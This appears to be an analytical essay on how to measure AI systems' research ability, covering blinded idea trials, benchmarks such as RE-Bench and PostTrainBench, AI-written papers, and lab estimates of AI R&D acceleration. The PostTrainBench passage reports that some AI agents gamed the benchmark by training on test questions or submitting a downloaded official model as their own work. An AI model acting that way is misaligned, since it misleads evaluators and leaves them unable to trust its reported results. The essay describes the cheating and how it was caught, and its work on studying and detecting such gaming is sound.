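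In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the AI ideas were as good as they looked by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea (19 projects) or an AI idea (24). Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

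| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost almost two points overall, while the human ideas lost 0.63. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. They went from scoring higher than the human ideas to scoring lower, but the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The trial therefore establishes that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better.

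Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and scored it accordingly. Afterwards they saw that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives, and they noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that they had overlooked earlier. Regression to the mean may explain a little of the fall in scores, at most about half a point, because the AI ideas in the second trial had started with higher scores than the average AI idea in the first (5.38 against 4.83).

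Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so neither trial is much evidence of what current systems can do. The more lasting lesson is that blinding protects judgements from prejudice about the source, but they can still be wrong. In 2024, qualified experts who didn't know the source gave a statistically solid verdict on novelty, which no longer held after a hundred hours of work on each idea. Conference reviewers are less likely to make this mistake because they see results.

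### Letting the outcome decide

Some comparisons avoid the problem by not using judges. METR's RE-Bench, for example, has seven tasks, such as fine-tuning an old language model or making code for a graphics processor run faster. A program scores each solution on a scale where 0 matches the starting code's performance and 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best AI score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the tasks, and other models of the time may have done better. AI had therefore passed the expert baseline a year ago, but not the 1.27 that Manifold's question requires. Today's much stronger models have probably passed 1.27 too.

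Epoch AI does not conclude that AI research can be automated. The tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The result also almost exactly matched the median forecast of 1.1 for the end of 2025, so it gave forecasters little reason to change their minds.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents a larger task: post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. The agents were given a small raw model, a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The study used four raw models and seven tests, and compared the results with the official assistants that human teams had made from the same models. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes a team of agents designed for this task,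 adds scores from November.

| Who did the post-training | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (raw models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Nobody (raw models shown a few worked examples) | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| Human teams (official assistants) | 51.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 36% of the human teams' improvement over the raw models' score, and TrainExplorer achieved 72%. But raw models often fail simply because they answer in the wrong format, and a few worked examples raise their score to 18.1% without any training. Measured from that score, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 15% of the human teams' improvement and TrainExplorer 63%. Progress within 2026 was fast on either measure.

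The official assistants are a very challenging baseline, as Clark said, because talented researchers made them, but each side had an advantage. The human teams used thousands of hours of processor time, but they had to build a general-purpose assistant, while each agent had to do well on only one test. One agent raised a Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%. On creative writing, TrainExplorer averaged 35% and the official assistants 70%. Somebody would have to give human engineers the same ten hours, processor and target to learn whether 39% is a good score.

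An automatic score can also be gamed. Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded the official assistant and submitted it as their own work. They used a language model to check for such cheating and gave any flagged run the raw model's score.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to research because the agent has to improve a machine learning method, not just tune a model. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods, and trailed them in all twelve areas. Here too the system is compared with existing methods, as when Google's ScientistTwo tries to beat published results. Such comparisons show whether a system has caught up with the field's best work, but not how it compares with a researcher given the same resources.

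### Complete papers

The 2026 comparison that best matches the research question is not blind. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model access for each paper, plus processor time. They couldn't look up the human findings, which were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

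The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested those hypotheses on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

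The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and after months on the same question they had reason to prefer their own approach. That bias probably didn't cause the rejections. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers throughout the project, and in dozens of rounds the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The larger gap in the design is that the same judges didn't score the original papers. Outside experts could have read each pair of papers without knowing which one AI had written.

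Two medical studies blinded their judges but lacked other controls. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five papers by an AI system and 15 published conference papers by humans, after the researchers had removed the human papers' templates, fonts and layouts. The researchers favoured highly cited human papers, which made the comparison demanding, but the human authors had worked on different questions and with different budgets from the AI system. The experts rated novelty, coherence, coverage, clarity and reproducibility, none of which depends directly on whether the results are true.

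*MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes case reports, which are accounts of individual patients. For each of five pairs, clinicians saw a patient's details and images alongside one generated and one published report, then picked the stronger report and guessed which was generated. Most guessed correctly in three pairs or fewer, which the researchers took to mean that most could not consistently tell the difference. This criterion is loose, because a clinician with a 60% chance of being right about each pair would get three or fewer right about two times in three. Writing up a known case also requires much less research than a conference paper does.

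### Whether judges stay blind

Judges can often tell from the text whether a human or an AI wrote it. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human-written ones. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader correctly identified the source of 108 of 120 introductions to research articles. The reader recognized all 30 AI-written introductions produced with prompts that guided the model through a standard scheme for structuring an argument, but only 24 of the 30 produced with basic prompts. Extra guidance on how to argue evidently doesn't make AI writing harder to recognize, and may make it easier.

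In other studies, judges performed close to chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts. Results probably depend on the text's length, the model that wrote it and how much AI writing the judges have read, so every trial needs to test its own blinding.

Si and colleagues' uniform rewriting seems to have worked for proposals of about a thousand words. Rewriting a nine-page paper would be harder, because someone would have to check that every claim was preserved, and the charts and code may still reveal the author. Rewriting also removes differences in clarity, which are a legitimate part of a paper's quality. The follow-up trial avoided this problem by having people carry out all the projects and write all the papers. However, that works only for testing ideas, because the AI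 system does none of the remaining research.

Blinding is even harder when judges use AI. In the physics study, leading AI models identified the source of the proposals almost perfectly, so a judge who consults a chatbot may learn whether a human or an AI wrote each one.

Acceptance has the same weakness, and conferences don't normally measure it. The organisers of a trial can ask judges to guess the source after scoring. But a judge may guess "AI" because the paper is bad, so looking only at the judges who guessed wrong, as if they had been truly blind, could bias the comparison.

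### Tastes, budgets and the choice of question

Expert judges come from the same community as conference reviewers and like the same things. In the 2024 trial, the overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.10 with feasibility. Si and colleagues' judges also agreed with each other less than conference reviewers do, scoring 56% on a measure where chance gives 50%, compared with 66% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. More judges would average out the noise but not the shared preferences, so a system tuned to win reviewers' approval could do well in a blinded trial for the same bad reasons it could get papers accepted.

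Matching budgets creates a difficulty that acceptance doesn't have. People produce conference papers with whatever time and money they can find, but a trial has to define what counts as an equal budget. Equal hours, equal spending and equal computing are very different things when an agent can read a hundred papers in minutes, and the choice may decide the winner. Kirgis and colleagues' agents finished early with money left over, so a longer deadline might not have helped them much, while human researchers can make good use of extra months. Running the same comparison at several budgets would show where one side overtakes the other.

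Most of these trials also give the system its research question. RE-Bench and PostTrainBench even specify the metric to improve. The 2024 trial tested the choice of an idea, but only within a set topic. Peer-review acceptance tests this choice better, at least when people don't filter the system's ideas, because reviewers can reject a dull one. A trial could let both sides choose their questions, but then one side could do better because it chose an easier question, which matching was supposed to prevent.

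Good trials are also expensive. In their follow-up, Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 a review. That comes to roughly $120,000 for 43 projects, before computing costs. Another 23 people signed up but did not finish. The trial was still too small to settle which ideas were better in the end. If the true difference was the 0.56 points they observed, and ideas vary in quality about as much as in the first trial, a study would need around 70 projects on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the same rates, that would cost about $400,000. The results would also be late, as they were for the 2025 paper, which appeared a year after the model it tested was released.

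Developers who submit to a conference get their judges for free, because volunteers do the reviewing. Si and colleagues paid their own reviewers, partly to avoid adding to the volunteers' workload. Most of the money in their trial went to the researchers who carried out the projects. A shadow evaluation avoids that expense because the human authors have already done the research. Conferences receive thousands of suitable papers every year, but each is useful only until it becomes public, so the organisers would need authors to volunteer their research questions before posting their papers online.

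## What would acceptances have to show to inform forecasts of automated research?

Most forecasters who ask about AI-written papers do so because they want to know whether AI will take over AI research and whether AI will then improve faster. An acceptance is relevant to these questions only if the paper is sound and contains a useful result, the result speeds up AI research, and faster research leads to faster progress in AI.

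### Where the chain can break

An accepted paper can be wrong, as audits of AI-written papers have found, or correct but of no use to anyone. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, writes that his colleagues use AI to generate a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. If a paper costs $140, developers can likewise afford to have a system write up even its weaker ideas.

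A useful result may still not help the companies that build the leading models. AI scientist systems mostly run small experiments, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that only emerge at larger scales. If a method does work at scale, engineers still have to build it into a training run. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this involves writing evaluations, building the infrastructure for large tests and catching bugs, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

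Companies also have reasons to keep their best results to themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of its key evidence because Anthropic removed details that could help other developers go faster. The papers companies submit are therefore probably weighted towards results they lose little by disclosing.

The last step can fail because faster researchers still have to wait for computers. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for the pace of research and development (R&D):

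*R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45*

If computing power stays the same, researchers have to become about 3.5 times as productive for R&D to go twice as fast. The exponents behind this estimate are uncertain, and Davidson thinks recent progress at Anthropic already rules out the most pessimistic views about computing power as a bottleneck. But he expects computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

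### Writing papers is a small part of the job

Using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI divides its researchers' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing papers is one part of the last phase, along with giving feedback and reporting status. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages, from coming up with ideas to analysing results, and does not include publication.

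Suppose writing papers takes up 10% of researchers' time at an AI company, which is probably an overestimate. If AI made the writing instantaneous, researchers would work 11% faster (1/0.9), and by Greenblatt's formula R&D would go only 6% faster. If AI instead took over the designing, building, running and analysing, and these made up 80% of the job, researchers would be five times as fast and R&D about 2.4 times as fast.

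An acceptance can inform forecasts even if the accepted paper is useless, because the skills a system needed to produce the paper matter much more than the paper itself. This is the best reason for forecasters to pay attention to acceptances. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas, which reviewers do judge.

The argument assumes that skills carry over from small, self-contained projects to a company's own systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). This suggests caution, because an agent that is very good at one part of AI research can evidently be poor at another.

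### A report that would count

The announcements of 2025 left out much of what a forecaster would need. A more useful report would meet eight conditions:

- The developer registers its submissions in advance. Before the system starts, an outside body records the model, the number of papers, the venue, the budget and the definition of success. Otherwise the developer can stop at the first acceptance or decide afterwards what counts as one.
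- The developer discloses every attempt, including abandoned ideas, crashed experiments and drafts that it used only for training. Unreported failures can make an acceptance almost worthless as evidence about the system.
- A log lists each choice a person made and the options they rejected, because choosing the best of 25 ideas is part of the research. The developer could also submit some papers picked at random from the same batch, which would show how much the human choices helped.
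- The papers go to a main track or another venue with a known bar. Somebody has to have measured how often the venue accepts weak papers, as NeurIPS did in 2021. A workshop could qualify by doing the same.
- The developer releases the artifacts, which reviewers seldom check, and outsiders audit a random sample of the papers. A developer who doesn't know which papers the auditors will pick has to keep all of them in order.
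- The system has not practised on the reviewers who judge it, since a high score might then reflect only their tastes. Many human reviewers now consult language models, so the developer should also name every automated reviewer it used.
- The report gives the cost per accepted paper, including failures and staff time. If a system spends $140 on each paper and the venue accepts one in 20, an accepted paper costs $2,800. Five hours of human checking per paper, at $100 an hour, would raise that to $12,800. Companies will hand over research only where AI is cheaper or better than people, so this figure affects how soon they do it.
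- The developer repeats the same protocol with each new generation of models, without changing the software around them. A single acceptance rate shows how good a system is now, but a forecast needs to know how fast it is improving.

Sakana AI's experiment met only some of these conditions. A report that met all eight would show how often a system writes good papers, at what price and with how much help. It would not show whether the system's skills are useful inside an AI company or whether limited computing power would hold back any gains.

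### How many papers it would take

Suppose the true acceptance rate is 25% for one generation of a system and 50% for the next. A trial should have a good chance of detecting such a large improvement. For an 80% chance, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of papers needed from each generation is

*n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two acceptance rates and *p̄* is their average. With rates of 0.25 and 0.5, this is (1.342 + 0.557)² ÷ 0.0625, or 57.7. The trial therefore needs about 58 papers per group, or 116 in total.

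Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. Telling a 50% acceptance rate from a 40% rate takes 388 papers per group. But a developer whose system has a true rate of 50% needs only about 26 papers to show that it beats a known rate of 25%.

The formula also assumes the papers succeed or fail independently. If a system wrote three papers on each topic, and outcomes within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need 40% more papers, or about 81 per group. Giving each paper its own topic would avoid this increase.

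At three reviews per paper, 116 papers require 348 reviews, too many for a workshop like ICBINB, which reviewed 43 papers. One such trial would add little to the load of a main conference like ICLR, which received 19,525 submissions for 2026. But if ten developers each tested two generations, they would add 1,160 papers, or about 6%, and the conference would need 83 more area chairs handling 14 papers each. Reviewers are volunteers, and they would have good reason to resent reviewing papers that a developer intends to withdraw.

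Paid panels could do most of this work. Si and colleagues paid $50 per review for short papers, but a thorough review of a full paper and its code might cost $500. At that price, 348 reviews, or three for each of 116 papers, would cost $174,000. Generating a paper with Google's ScientistTwo costs about $3,800, so 116 papers from a similar system would cost about $441,000, more than the reviews.

A panel could also examine the artifacts. Its main disadvantage is that nobody would know at first how strict it was. The organisers could find out by mixing in human papers recently submitted to a main track, without telling the panel which were which. They could also include some of the previous generation's papers in each new round, to check whether the panel had become more lenient.

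The developer could pay for all this, but somebody else should choose the reviewers. Even then, a panel's approval would impress people less than a real acceptance, because no researcher's career depends on it. That hardly matters for measuring success rates. Occasionally submitting papers to a real conference, with the organisers' consent, would show whether the panel's standards matched the field's.

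### Measuring research inside the laboratories

Forecasters can skip most of the chain by looking at what AI does inside the companies that develop it. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

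When OpenAI published earlier figures in September, it described how it measures success. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The company excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain, which probably removes some of the open-ended work that matters most to research.

The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose the only tasks were checking training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference coding, where they succeed 25% of the time. If the share of checks rose from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could rule this out by giving old and new models the same fixed set of tasks.

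The Rundown AI also summarises OpenAI's interviews with its researchers, who complained about the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the recent model GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for that model's successor. This is weak evidence because it relies on the researchers' memories, but unlike any workshop acceptance so far, it concerns ideas that went into a leading model.

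Other studies measure uplift. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers could use AI on some tasks but not others. According to Kwa, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now, and METR can no longer run such a trial because too many programmers are unwilling to work without AI.

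Kwa instead estimates uplift from the amount of code people write. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model would put uplift at √8, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, R&D would then go about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's own estimate of uplift is slightly lower, about 2.5, because some of the extra code may be verbose or barely useful.

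METR's November assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous year and a half (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8).

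The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that companies have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments when their researchers become more productive, and that this added computing power explains much of the acceleration.

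The assessment is still far more relevant to forecasts than any acceptance so far, and it changed people's minds. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

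Staff surveys are much less reliable than benchmark scores. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster on average. If that held for all research labour, Greenblatt's formula would imply R&D nearly four times as fast, about double what METR found.

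The companies' interests are a more serious problem. Fast progress attracts investors, but a company that admits to a doubling may have to take the precautions it has promised. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. The two versions are compatible, but the public one is more reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

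Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic and reached its own conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement. By contrast, anyone can look up which papers a conference accepted, and a small company or a university can submit papers without opening its internal records to an auditor.

The laboratory figures deserve more weight than acceptances in forecasts of the pace of AI progress, despite the companies' interests, because they avoid most of the steps where an inference from papers can fail. Acceptances gathered under the eight conditions would be most useful as an outside check on research judgement, which task success rates measure badly. If OpenAI's agents kept completing more tasks while the acceptance rate in a fixed trial stayed flat, a forecaster should suspect that the agents were getting better at carrying out instructions but not at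 deciding what to study.

### A better forecasting question

Metaculus's question about papers with an AI author depends mainly on whether a conference allows one. A version about research ability could read:

> What percentage of an AI scientist system's papers will a blinded panel of human experts accept in the first independent, preregistered trial of such a system to begin in 2027?

The trial would need at least 58 papers. The system would receive only the name of a subfield and a fixed budget, and nobody could choose among its ideas or drafts. Any paper it failed to finish would count as a rejection. The panel would also judge at least as many new human submissions to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and the organisers would set the bar so that a quarter of the human papers passed. An auditor would check a random sample from both groups, and the organisers would publish the failure rates with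 the trial's result.

A result of 25% would mean that the system's papers did as well as typical human submissions, and 50% would mean they did considerably better. A percentage is more useful than a yes or no because it would show a rise from 5% to 20%, which is a large improvement even though it falls short of parity. If nobody ran such a trial, the question would be void, so forecasters wouldn't have to guess whether anyone would pay for one.

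Anyone planning such a trial can also check beforehand whether its result would change forecasts. As in METR's 2025 pilot study, they could ask forecasters for the probability of a threefold acceleration of AI progress, in this case before 2031. Forecasters would give one probability assuming the panel accepts more than half of the system's papers, and another assuming it accepts fewer than a tenth. If the two probabilities are the same, the forecasters do not expect to learn anything about automated research from the trial, and the money would be better spent on another measurement.
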